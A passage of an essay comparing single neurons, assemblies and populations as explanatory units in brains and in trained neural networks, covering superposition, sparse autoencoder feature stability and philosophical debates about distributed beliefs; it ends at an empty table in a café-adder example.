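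The claim that particular cells explain a behaviour is then true only for a limited time. If 500 place cells represent a track on Monday and only 100 of them still do so two weeks later, the other 400 cannot explain why the mouse still knows its way around.

The evidence for concept cells can't show whether their responses drift over time. Quian Quiroga and colleagues held the second session soon after the first because recording conditions could change within hours, so they observed the Aniston neuron's response to Aniston on only one day.

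Supporters of the population doctrine often reply that the relations between activity patterns may stay the same while the cells change. In the plain code for drinks, suppose that the left unit means "coffee" and the right unit means "hot" on Monday, and that by Friday they have exchanged roles. Any two drinks still differ in as many units as before, but hot tea has changed from 01 to 10, which was Monday's pattern for iced coffee. Anyone who still uses Monday's labels will mistake hot tea for iced coffee. So stable relations aren't enough by themselves. The neurons that receive the pattern must adjust too, or the code must change only in ways that don't affect them.

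Defenders of assemblies can point out that Hebb expected some members to drop out and others to join, so turnover doesn't contradict his theory. They can also cite Ziv and colleagues' experiment, in which the cells active on both of two days still responded to the same places and were enough to work out where the mouse was. An assembly might therefore persist through overlapping membership, as a club does. But if every member may eventually be replaced, defenders need some other reason to call it the same assembly. They can't argue that it still produces the same behaviour if the assembly is meant to explain that behaviour.

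Another reply is that drift varies with how strongly neurons' activity is coupled. *Organization of hippocampal CA3 into correlated cell assemblies* (2023) compared place cells in two parts of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1. The activity of CA3 cells depended more on that of their peers, and they also responded to places more precisely and stably. Hebb's theory would predict this, since members of an assembly constrain one another's activity. CA3 and CA1 also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that coupling causes the stability, but it suggests that CA1, where Ziv and colleagues worked, may be an unusually unfavourable place to look for lasting assemblies.

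Defenders can also point to the interventions. The ensembles that Carrillo-Reid and colleagues created remained active together on consecutive days, and the cells that Liu and colleagues labelled could still trigger freezing on days after the shocks. So particular cells can keep their effect for at least that long, but neither experiment covered the weeks over which drift is most obvious. A more direct test would stimulate the same two neurons every week and check whether they still recalled the ensemble and made the mouse lick after most of the ensemble's other members had changed.

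### The three units on the four tests

The table scores each unit by its best evidence.

| | Single cell | Assembly | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | good for concept cells, poor for many others | good for the stimulus or event used to find it | good for whatever variables the researcher chooses to decode |
| Prediction | weak alone, strong when a few very selective cells are combined | good for a simple trained behaviour | usually the best, but with weights fitted by computer |
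| Intervention | works when the cell arouses others | strongest evidence | possible for whole areas, rarely for a chosen pattern |
| Coverage | very low | low, since most recorded activity belongs to no known assembly | highest among the recorded neurons |

The scores for reading are less comparable than they look. Experimenters label a concept cell by the pictures that activate it, and the patient's mistake about the Baha'i Temple helped confirm that the label was roughly right. They labelled the assembly by the go stimulus because they had looked for neurons active during it. "Go ensemble" could mean stripes moving in a certain direction, the expectation of water or the decision to lick, and the experiment with two neurons would probably have had the same result in each case.

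The assembly does best on intervention partly because experimenters can manipulate it with current tools. Two beams of light can activate an ensemble, but imposing a chosen pattern on a whole population would require controlling thousands of neurons at once. Interventions on brains can also mislead. Hu and colleagues point out that suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain prevents the bird from singing properly, but after permanent damage to the same region its song recovers. Sudden silencing disturbs other circuits that depend on the region, so the immediate effect exaggerates the region's own contribution.

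All three units have poor coverage compared with the eight multiplexer rules, which account for every case. The 14 neurons of a go ensemble are the observed part of a group whose full size nobody has measured. Even a population recording usually samples a tiny fraction of a brain area, for minutes or hours, while an animal does one task.

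## Neurons and features in trained neural networks

In an artificial neural network, an experimenter can read the activity of every neuron, switch any of them off and run the same input again. If the neurons still don't explain what the network does, the reason can't be limited recordings. Either neurons are the wrong parts, or explanation by parts doesn't work for this system.

### Neurons with one meaning or several

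Some neurons in trained networks respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several that seem unrelated. Reing and colleagues mention neurons that respond to both cats and the fronts of cars. Cats and cars may share some subtle visual detail, but Reing and colleagues think it more likely that several features use the same neuron.

*Network Dissection* (2017), by David Bau and colleagues, was an early systematic attempt to name neurons in image networks. It used images whose contents people had labelled. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, it scored each label by how well it overlapped with a neuron's activity, pixel by pixel. Bau and colleagues also replaced the neurons with random mixtures of them. The mixtures carried the same information but matched far fewer labels, so the individual neurons were better parts than arbitrary combinations.

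A neuron may respond to something easy to name and still matter little to the network. Ari Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, removed neurons from image networks and measured the loss of accuracy. How selectively a neuron responded to one class of image was a poor guide to how much accuracy the network lost without it.

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, searched for selective neurons in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it records of emergency patients and four outcomes to predict, and used the patients' diagnostic codes as concepts. For each concept, they ranked all 2,304 neurons by how much information their activity gave about it. They then calculated

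surprisal = −log(rank / 2,304),

selectivity = surprisal for one concept / total surprisal for all concepts.

A perfect grandmother cell would have a selectivity of 1, but the highest value found was 0.73, for a neuron that ranked fifth for congenital malformations with a surprisal of 6.13. Another neuron ranked first for transport accidents, but its selectivity was only 0.30 because it ranked high for other concepts too. The best pair of neuron and concept was statistically significant for two of the four outcomes. Even for those two, a high rank doesn't guarantee a strong response, because one neuron will always rank first even if all of them respond weakly.

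*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), a follow-up study of a newer version of TabPFN, replaced the ranks with the amount of information itself. Fewer than 1% of the neurons were significantly informative about a concept and selective for it. One of them responded to diseases of the circulatory system. So a simple search can find readable neurons, but they make up very little of this network.

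### Three features in two neurons

Neurons could have several meanings because the network stores more features than it has neurons. A *feature* is a direction in the space of neural activity that someone takes to stand for one property. With more features than neurons, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so some overlap, an arrangement called *superposition*.

The simplest example has two neurons and three features. Their directions point 120 degrees apart:

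feature 1 = (1, 0), feature 2 = (−1/2, 0.87), feature 3 = (−1/2, −0.87).

The first neuron's activity is 1 for feature 1 and −1/2 for each of the others. The second neuron responds to features 2 and 3 with opposite signs, so neither neuron has a single meaning.

To read a feature, one multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results.

| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
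|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If negative readings count as zero, a single active feature reads correctly. Two active features each read at half their actual strength, and three cancel out completely.

This trade-off is worthwhile only if features are rarely active together. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, the readings are wrong about 5% of the time when at least one feature is active. If each feature is active half the time, this rises to 57%. Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied the trade-off in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), where small networks used superposition more as the features became sparser.

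In a larger layer of 768 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.04, compared with 0.5 in this example. One active feature then barely disturbs the reading of another, although small disturbances add up when many features are active.

Superposition also makes the features hard to recover from the neurons. Features 1 and 2 at strength 1 produce the same activity as features 1 and 2 at strength 2 with feature 3 at strength 1, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Choosing between these descriptions requires a further assumption, such as that the one with fewer active features is right.

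### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* builds in that assumption. It is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the calculation has two steps:

f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec.

Here x is the layer's activity and f lists the strengths of the features. The function σ sets many of the strengths to zero and allows none to be negative. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so W_dec is the dictionary. The second step adds up the active features, and x̂ is the resulting imitation of x. Training adjusts both sets of weights (W) and constants (b) to reduce

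loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · S(f).

The first term measures how much the imitation differs from the original. The second penalizes using many features or strong ones, often by adding up their strengths, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features.

Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on one 768-number layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model. In the dictionary with 24,576 features, about 43 (0.17%) are active at a time. This is sparser than Waydo and colleagues' estimate of 0.54% for human concept cells.

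A dictionary therefore turns an unreadable list of 768 numbers into a short list of features and their strengths. To describe a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most, or ask a language model to do so. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested such descriptions by measuring how well they distinguished texts that activate a feature from texts that don't. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some features scored higher, including one for adverbs of frequency like "often", which scored 0.94.

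A plausible name for a feature is weak evidence that the network learned the concept. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders yielded plausible explanations even for language models with random weights.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

If the features are the network's real parts, a larger dictionary should contain the features of a smaller one and perhaps some that the smaller one lacks. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. They compared the features' directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For GPT-2, they counted a feature as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, meaning an angle of more than about 45 degrees.

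By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary were missing from a dictionary half its size. For example, the larger dictionary had a feature for "make sure", but the smaller one had nothing similar. On texts that activated this feature, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29. Adding new features generally improved the smaller dictionary, which shows that it was incomplete.

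The penalty causes a different problem in large dictionaries. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions of length 1. A blue square activates both at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single dictionary feature for "blue square" can produce the same activity at strength 1.41, for a penalty of only 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours adding this feature to the sparse autoencoder even if the network treats colour and shape separately. A unit for each combination was one proposed remedy for the binding problem, but here the method of analysis may have created the combined feature.

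Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It rewrote each one as a sum of about four directions from a new set of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

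The decomposition explained only 55% of the variation among the feature directions, and it doesn't show that GPT-2 assembles "Einstein" from these pieces. But it is hard to argue that "Einstein" is a basic part when a slightly different use of the same method divides it further. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

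A sparse autoencoder starts training with random weights, which depend on a number called a *seed*. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of sparse autoencoders that differed only in their seeds, then matched up the features in each pair. They called a feature shared if its similarity to its partner was at least 0.7, both for the weights that detect the feature and for its direction in the dictionary.

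Only 30% of features were shared between dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, with dictionaries of about 33,000 features, 42% were shared. Even among nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the others. Many of these were readable. One, whose explanation scored 0.865, was for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

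The result depends partly on the method. Older sparse autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than TopK ones did, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a complete list of the features the network uses.

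Gerasimov and colleagues replied with a larger experiment. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on a layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%. Most features reappeared in almost every run or in almost none. (They compared only the directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes Paulo and Belrose's requirement that the detecting weights match too as a stricter criterion, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.)

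The features that rarely reappeared were also less important. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their explanations more often mentioned fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for the difference in activity, but removing the unstable features still worsened GPT-2's predictions much less.

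They also found that unstable features from different seeds occupied much the same region of activity space. Suppose the activity in the two-neuron example is spread evenly in all directions. Three features 120 degrees apart then describe it just as well as the same three turned by 60 degrees. Every feature in one set is 60 degrees from the nearest feature in the other, a similarity of only 0.5, so no feature counts as shared even though both sets describe the same plane.

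This reply answers the worry that unstable features are just noise, but it doesn't restore a unique list of parts, because no set of directions within the shared region is more correct than another. The region is also large, since by one measure the unstable features occupy around 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones.

Other work from 2026 suggests that agreement depends heavily on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, about 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could. *PhysSAE* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to networks that solve physics equations. The average similarity between matched features was only about 0.35, but a measure of the localisation of causal effects stayed stable when the networks themselves were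 retrained.

Researchers can also match features by their effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares the effects of removing each of two matched features. In DINOv2, an image network, the share of pairs that passed this test rose between layers 6 and 11. Whether a feature that passes also keeps its name in the other dictionary is still open.

### What a dictionary leaves out

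The sum of the active features never matches the layer's activity exactly. Even in the two-neuron example, no standard sparse autoencoder with three features can read every case correctly. The reading for feature 1 must be 1 whether feature 1 is active alone or with feature 2, so feature 2 must add nothing to that reading. The same is true of feature 3. But the three directions sum to zero, so feature 1 must add nothing either, and the reading can't show whether feature 1 is active.

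In GPT-2, larger dictionaries shrink the error but don't eliminate it.

| Features in the dictionary | Active on average | Error | Prediction recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 44 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 24,576 | 43 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

For the last column, Leask and colleagues replaced the layer's activity with the imitation and had GPT-2 predict the next word. The percentage is the share of the damage from wiping out the layer that the imitation avoids. Wiping out a layer does enormous damage, so the percentages make the results look better than they are. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a more informative comparison in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). When they passed GPT-4's activity through a dictionary of 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its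 computing power.

A second gap arises when a network doesn't represent a concept as a single direction. Leask and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and colleagues (2024), who found that a group of GPT-2 features for the days of the week forms a circle. If the seven days are equally spaced, each is about 51 degrees from the next, and a network can work out "two days after Monday" by rotating Monday's direction by about 103 degrees. A dictionary could give each day its own easily named feature, but the calculation relies on the order of the days, which is in the angles between the features and not in any one of them.

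Such circles may also explain some of the disagreement between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues mention an argument by Bhalla and colleagues (2026) that a concept with several dimensions can be divided into directions in more than one valid way.

Dictionaries have also done poorly against simpler methods. One can find a direction for a known concept by averaging the activity over texts that contain it and subtracting the average over texts that don't. *AxBench* (2025) found this better than sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts. For steering what a model writes about, asking the model in the prompt worked best. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, compared classifiers based on dictionary features with standard methods on 113 sets of labelled texts. The features sometimes did better, but adding them to the standard methods gave no consistent improvement.

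Kenny Peng and colleagues (2025) replied that these comparisons start from concepts people already know, while dictionaries are most useful for discovering unknown ones. This is a good defence of dictionaries, since the subtraction method needs someone to name the concept first. But the comparisons are still discouraging evidence about whether dictionaries find a network's parts. If a dictionary had isolated the variables a network uses, its features should be hard to beat at detecting and changing those concepts.

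### Chunks of population activity

In *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) look for recurring activity patterns instead of splitting each pattern into features. They call the recurring patterns *chunks*, after the units into which people group what they see and hear.

To find the chunk for "cheese" in Llama 3 8B, Wu and colleagues averaged the network's activity over the places where the word had just occurred. They kept only the neurons that stayed close to their average every time. New activity counted as "cheese" if those neurons were close enough to their averages. The method identified "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" with few errors, though less reliably in later layers. Wu and colleagues suggest that later layers do more to distinguish the contexts in which a word appears, and that averaging would blur these distinctions.

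Setting the chosen neurons to their "cheese" values made the model tend to write about cheese, and setting them to zero could make it avoid the word. The group therefore affects what the model writes, but we learn little from this about what each neuron contributes.

A small network learned from strings of letters in which AB sometimes appeared by itself and sometimes as part of ABCD or CDAB. After training, the network had more distinct patterns than before, and Wu and colleagues think it used them to tell apart identical letters that lead to different predictions. A list with one pattern per letter would leave out these differences in context.

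Finding a chunk this way requires knowing what to look for. Wu and colleagues also tried a version without labels, which learned 2,000 typical patterns for each layer from the text of Jane Austen's *Emma*. Some corresponded closely to parts of speech, such as possessive nouns. This version matches each moment's activity only to the most similar pattern, so if a word is both a plural noun and about food, one pattern has to cover both properties. A dictionary of features could list them separately.

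### Networks rebuilt to be readable

Other researchers change the network itself. In Tamkin and colleagues' codebook networks, each codebook selects the k vectors closest in direction to the current activity and passes on only their sum, so this step leaves no unexplained remainder.

The method can separate features in superposition. In the network trained on number sequences, some codebook vectors stood for a particular digit after a particular state. There are 686 such combinations but only 128 neurons in a layer. When 128 vectors were active at a time instead of one, 95.8% of the network's moves were valid, almost as many as in the original. Greater accuracy therefore required a longer list of active parts.

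The loss of accuracy was larger on ordinary text. Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks in the attention layers of a language model with 410 million parameters and allowed eight active vectors in each codebook. The model's accuracy at predicting the next word or fragment fell from 50.5% to 46.7%, which is about as accurate as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Activating vectors associated with a topic, such as dragons, made the codebook models write about it.

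In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues forced most of a network's weights to be zero during training, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed everything that the network didn't need for a simple task, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark. In what remained, one unit responded to any quotation mark and another distinguished single from double marks. These units resemble the two in the plain code for drinks, which also have ordinary names.

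These networks are the best evidence that learned parts can be readable without a separate dictionary, but they are far less capable than ordinary networks of the same size. Gao and colleagues reported that they couldn't yet scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the networks readable. An explanation of such a network also may not apply to an ordinary network that does the same task.

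### If-then rules for features

Researchers usually name a feature from examples, which don't show how the network produces the feature. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes features in the attention layers of GPT-2 small by rules that resemble Holland's. These layers bring information from earlier words to the current one.

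Each earlier word gets an attention score, and its share of the attention is proportional to e raised to that score. Each word also has a value, which measures how much it raises or lowers the feature. The total effect on the feature is the sum of each word's share multiplied by its value.

The simplest rules have the form "if an earlier word is 'If' and the current word is 'then', activate the feature". Friedman and colleagues call these *skip-gram* rules, because any number of words can separate the two. Another feature responds to "com" after "://", which suggests the end of a web address. But "twitter" earlier in the text suppresses this feature, so its full description also needs an *absence* rule.

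An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose "://" has a score of 2 and a value of 1, and a neutral word has a score and value of 0. "://" gets 88% of the attention, so the total is 0.88. If "twitter" also appears, with a score of 3 and a value of −1, it gets 71% of the attention and "://" gets 26%. The total falls to −0.45 and the feature stays off.

Someone who looked only at texts that strongly activate this feature would see web addresses and could easily miss the exception. The two rules are like the default and exception in the simulated frog's hierarchy, but here the exception takes attention away from the default and pushes the total down instead of outbidding another rule.

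According to Friedman and colleagues, around 100 skip-gram rules describe most of the features well. They tested the rules on texts that activated a feature most strongly and on texts that didn't activate it at all, which leaves out the harder cases in between. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules fitted them less well. Absence rules are common, but their exact share is uncertain because the paper gives it as over a quarter, over a third and a majority of features in different places.

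Some features also depend on how often a word occurs. For example, one is more active when "games" appears several times. Such a counting rule, like the rule that most of five digits are 1, is awkward to write as a list of separate conditions.

Rule descriptions also have the weaknesses of dictionaries, because their conditions refer to features from a sparse autoencoder, and a different dictionary might give different rules. Conditions in the first layer can refer to actual words, but those in later layers refer to features that need their own rules, so a complete description can become very long even if each rule is clear.

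### How far a feature resembles a cell assembly

Like a cell assembly, a feature usually involves many neurons, each of which takes part in many other features. Only a few features are active at once.

But an assembly is a set of neurons that excite each other, whereas a feature is a direction, with a positive or negative number for every neuron in the layer. A feature can require one neuron to be less active than usual, as feature 2 does with the first neuron in the two-neuron example. A feature can also have any strength, while Hebb's assembly either ignites or doesn't.

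The most important difference is how activity spreads. Neurons within a layer of a transformer aren't connected to one another, and activity passes through the layers once for each word or word fragment, from first to last. Activating half of a feature's neurons in a layer therefore can't activate the other half. In the seven-cell network, any two members of assembly A could activate the other two.

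Suppose feature 2 is active in the two-neuron example and someone silences the second neuron. The remaining activity, (−1/2, 0), gives a reading of 1/4 for both feature 2 and feature 3, so nothing within the layer can show which of them was active. A later layer might restore the missing part from other information, but only if training has given it the right weights.

Features also don't keep themselves active. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so later layers can still use a feature that an earlier layer added. Attention gives the model access to features of earlier words. In both cases, the network stores the information, so neurons don't have to keep each other firing. A topic can also persist through a loop that includes the text the model writes. If an intervention makes a model write "cheese", that word becomes part of the model's input and can activate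 the same features again.

Chunks are closer to assemblies because they consist of particular neurons with a recurring pattern of activity. But Wu and colleagues set all the chosen neurons at once, just as the light in Liu and colleagues' experiment activated all the labelled cells of a fear memory. Neither test shows that the members excite each other. Neurons within one layer of Llama 3 can't, but those in a recurrent network feed back into one another at the next step. An experimenter could therefore activate half of a chunk in a recurrent network and see whether the rest became active.

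## Arguments that knowing the parts is not enough

Some philosophers argue that certain networks don't contain readable parts, so a better method wouldn't find them. Others accept that a part may be readable, but deny that reading it explains how the system works.

### Are there beliefs in a network?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, begin with how people ordinarily explain one another. In one example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he infers that the butler is lying. He may have used either belief or both, and in everyday thinking there is a fact about which he used. People can also lose a single belief, as when Henry wakes from a nap having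 forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator.

Ramsey and colleagues call this picture *propositional modularity*. In it, beliefs are separate states whose contents can be put into words, and a belief can cause one inference and play no part in another. Many older models of memory fit the picture, including those made of if-then rules, for which Ramsey and colleagues cite *Induction*, the book Holland co-wrote. In such models, some stored items are active during an inference and the others are dormant.

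They then trained a network that they thought had no such states. It has 16 input units, four hidden units (those between the input and the output) and one output unit. Each input codes a sentence, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the property. They trained it on 16 sentences until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The table gives the code for each property and the network's answers. For sentences outside the training set, brackets mark two correct answers and a dash marks one they don't report.

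| Property | Code | Dogs | Cats | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 00001111 | true | true | – |
| paws | 00110011 | true | true | – |
| legs | 00111100 | true | (true) | false |
| fleas | 00111111 | true | true | false |
| scales | 00110000 | false | (false) | true |
| fins | 00001100 | false | false | true |
| gills | 00000011 | – | false | true |

Every answer depends on many connections, and each connection helps with many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues also trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, but no particular difference was the added belief. (Separate training runs often end with different weights even on identical data, so the new sentence needn't be the cause of all these differences.)

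They conclude that if human memory works like this, nothing in the head is the belief that dogs have fur. Beliefs would then not exist, like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. They defend only this conditional, and say it is too early to tell whether human memory is such a network. The conditional also covers only networks proposed as models of thinking itself. If a network just describes how neurons implement a rule-based mind, the rules and beliefs still exist.

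The codes in the table suggest another reason why no part stands for "Dogs have fur". The codes for fur, paws, legs and fleas contain at least four 1s, while those for scales, fins and gills contain two. One rule therefore gives all 16 answers: a sentence is true if the animal is a fish or the property's code has at least four 1s, but not both. The rule also gives the two bracketed answers, and it makes "Fish have eggs" true because the code for eggs, 11001000, has only three 1s. This is the exclusive-or problem again, so the network needs hidden units that respond to combinations. We don't know whether the network learned this rule. If it did, it had no need to store the sentences separately, and anyone who knew the rule could predict every answer.

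### Looking for the missing beliefs

One natural reply is that the belief is a pattern of activity. For "Dogs have fur", the four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and no other sentence produces exactly this pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that the pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas beliefs last. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they weren't thinking about kangaroos. The network's disposition to produce the pattern does last, but the same weights underlie all its dispositions, so one can't say that one disposition was active while another wasn't.

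The philosopher Andy Clark replied that discrete states do appear at the level of clusters of activity. One could look for them here by recording the hidden values for every sentence and grouping the sentences with similar values. If the true sentences about dogs and cats formed one cluster, it would be a discrete state with a name, but it would be coarser than a belief, since both "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have paws" would belong to it. It would also last only as long as the activity did.

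Clark also replied that a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it, a test that doesn't require discrete states. Someone who sees a car crash and phones for help would not have phoned without believing that there had been a crash, but would have phoned without believing that cats have fur. Stich objects in *Do True Believers Exist?* that this test fails when one belief can stand in for another. If Clouseau used only his belief about the train, he might still have reached the same conclusion without it, by remembering that the hotel was closed. The test would then wrongly imply that his belief about the train didn't cause his conclusion. Deleting one of several overlapping multiplexer rules is misleading in the same way.

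Forster and Saidel answered the challenge more directly with a counterexample. According to Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), they described a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread over the network.

In an invented example, three memories share four connections to one output unit. Memory A links the input (1, 1, 1, 1) to the output 1, B links (1, −1, 1, −1) to 1, and C links (1, 1, −1, −1) to −1. Each memory adds its own amount to all four weights.

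| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's share | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B's share | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| C's share | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The output is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its total weight. Subtracting B's share changes all four weights, to 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The network still gives 1 for A's input and −1 for C's, but it now gives 0 for B's, so it has lost one memory, as Henry did.

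The shares also show which memories contribute on a given occasion. If only the first and third inputs are on, A and B each contribute 0.5 to the output and C contributes nothing. If the system acts whenever the output exceeds 0.4, it would still have acted with only one of A and B. Clark's test would therefore rule out both memories, even though the calculation shows that both took part.

This shows that distributed storage doesn't by itself rule out separate causal roles, but it doesn't show that the 16-sentence network has them. The example works because the three inputs don't interfere with one another and the output is a plain sum. In the 16-sentence network, sentences about dogs all share the same first eight digits, and hidden units don't simply add. Even in the example, many sets of shares add up to the same four totals, so someone who found the weights without knowing the network's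 history couldn't tell which three memories it had stored.

Egan thinks the argument fails even if nobody ever finds such shares. It assumes that a belief can be a cause only if it is a discrete structure in the network, and Ramsey and colleagues never defend that assumption. Scientists in other fields don't generally require this of causes. Geneticists, for example, treat the gene for sickle cell anaemia as one thing with one effect, although the gene's chemical structure may be of no special interest to biochemists. She adds that rule-and-symbol models have no worked-out account of long-held beliefs either, because they can't store a separate symbol for everything a person believes.

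Egan's reply is the strongest of these as a defence of beliefs, but it is little help in using beliefs to explain the network. If beliefs can be real without matching any structure in the network, we can't learn anything about which units do what from a list of someone's beliefs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another objection, that networks in which activity flows only forward are too weak to explain short-term memory. A network adequate for human thought would need more, perhaps including loops like those in Hebb's assemblies, and might contain states that the small network lacks. Stich later thought it very likely that "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false, because nothing settles how wrong a theory can be about a thing before we should say the thing doesn't exist.

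### Must a unit keep its content?

Duede's argument would apply to any content a unit might have, not just beliefs. In a fully distributed network, he reasons, every unit helps to represent every content, so changing one weight changes the representation of everything. He compares this to a Fourier transform, which turns a signal into a list of frequencies. Changing the signal at one moment alters the whole list. Adding one training example, training for longer or training again is enough to change the weights. A unit's content is therefore an accident of training, and there is no good reason to expect individual units to have a specific content at all.

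The argument starts from a claim that is too strong even for the 16-sentence network. The third and fourth digits of the input are on only for fish, so changing a weight from either of them can't affect any answer about dogs or cats. Activity also flows only forward, so changing a weight into one hidden unit doesn't affect how the other three respond. But retraining can change every weight at once, so this doesn't refute the claim that a unit's content could easily have been different.

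It is a further step to say that content which could have been different is not really content. The word "gift" means a present in English and poison in German. Its meaning is an accident of history, and English speakers can still rely on it. Likewise, if retraining turned the "hot" unit of the plain code for drinks into the "coffee" unit, the old label would still have been correct before the change. To explain one trained network, we need a unit's content to hold across inputs for as long as the explanation is meant to apply. We don't need it to hold across networks that might have existed instead. (For brains, where cells change their responses over weeks, even the first requirement can fail.)

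Duede could accept much of this. He allows that units may do something definite within a network, but he asks the stricter question of whether they correspond to parts of the world that the network models. Instability matters more for that question, because if two equally accurate networks divide the world up differently, we can't tell from their accuracy which division, if either, matches how the world is actually divided.

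Networks that differ unit by unit may still be similar at a less detailed level. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laakso and Cottrell found that networks with different structures developed strongly similar activity patterns when trained on the same task. This also weakens a claim by Ramsey and colleagues that the many possible networks which store "Dogs have fur" share nothing that a theory of networks could describe. But the similarity might not extend to systems that have learned different things. Two people know different facts about their grandmothers, so on any measure that reflects everything they know, their patterns for "grandmother" would differ greatly.

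Duede contrasts distributed codes with local ones and doesn't discuss sparse codes by name. His premise that every unit takes part in every content fits sparse codes badly. He counts a unit as taking part even when its output is zero, which is reasonable for a dense code, where an inactive unit is as informative as an active one. But if a unit responds to 0.54% of items, as Waydo and colleagues estimated for human concept cells, finding it active conveys about 7.5 bits and finding it inactive conveys less than 0.01. For any one item, each of the few active units is therefore far more informative than any inactive unit.

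Sparsity answers the objection that every unit takes part in everything. But sparse codes are no less subject to the accidents of training than dense ones, as the differences between sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds show. This limits how far one can generalise from a unit's label.

### From a readable part to a mechanism

Even if a unit has a stable content and removing it clearly affects behaviour, this may not be enough to show that one has found the mechanism. Duede gives an example of how quickly people draw even stronger conclusions. Researchers trained a network to predict a property of materials from the chemical elements in them. They found that its early layers grouped related elements, and they took the later layers to represent interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede objects that this assumes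 that the layers represent such things, which is what the researchers needed to prove.

People can test this kind of inference on a system whose design they already know. Jonas and Kording (2017), for example, applied neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor. A much smaller, invented circuit is enough to show what can go wrong.

Two customers at a café each order between zero and three cups, and a circuit adds the two numbers in binary. During the first week, nobody orders more than one cup. An experimenter notices that one of the circuit's gates is on whenever both customers order something and off otherwise. When she disables it, the total for two orders of one cup comes out as 0 instead of 2, and every other total is still right. She reports that she has found the unit for "two customers". The next week, people order more, and the gate stays off when both customers order two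 cups, so her description fit only the first week's orders.

| Cups ordered | Did both order? | Gate | Total | Total without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
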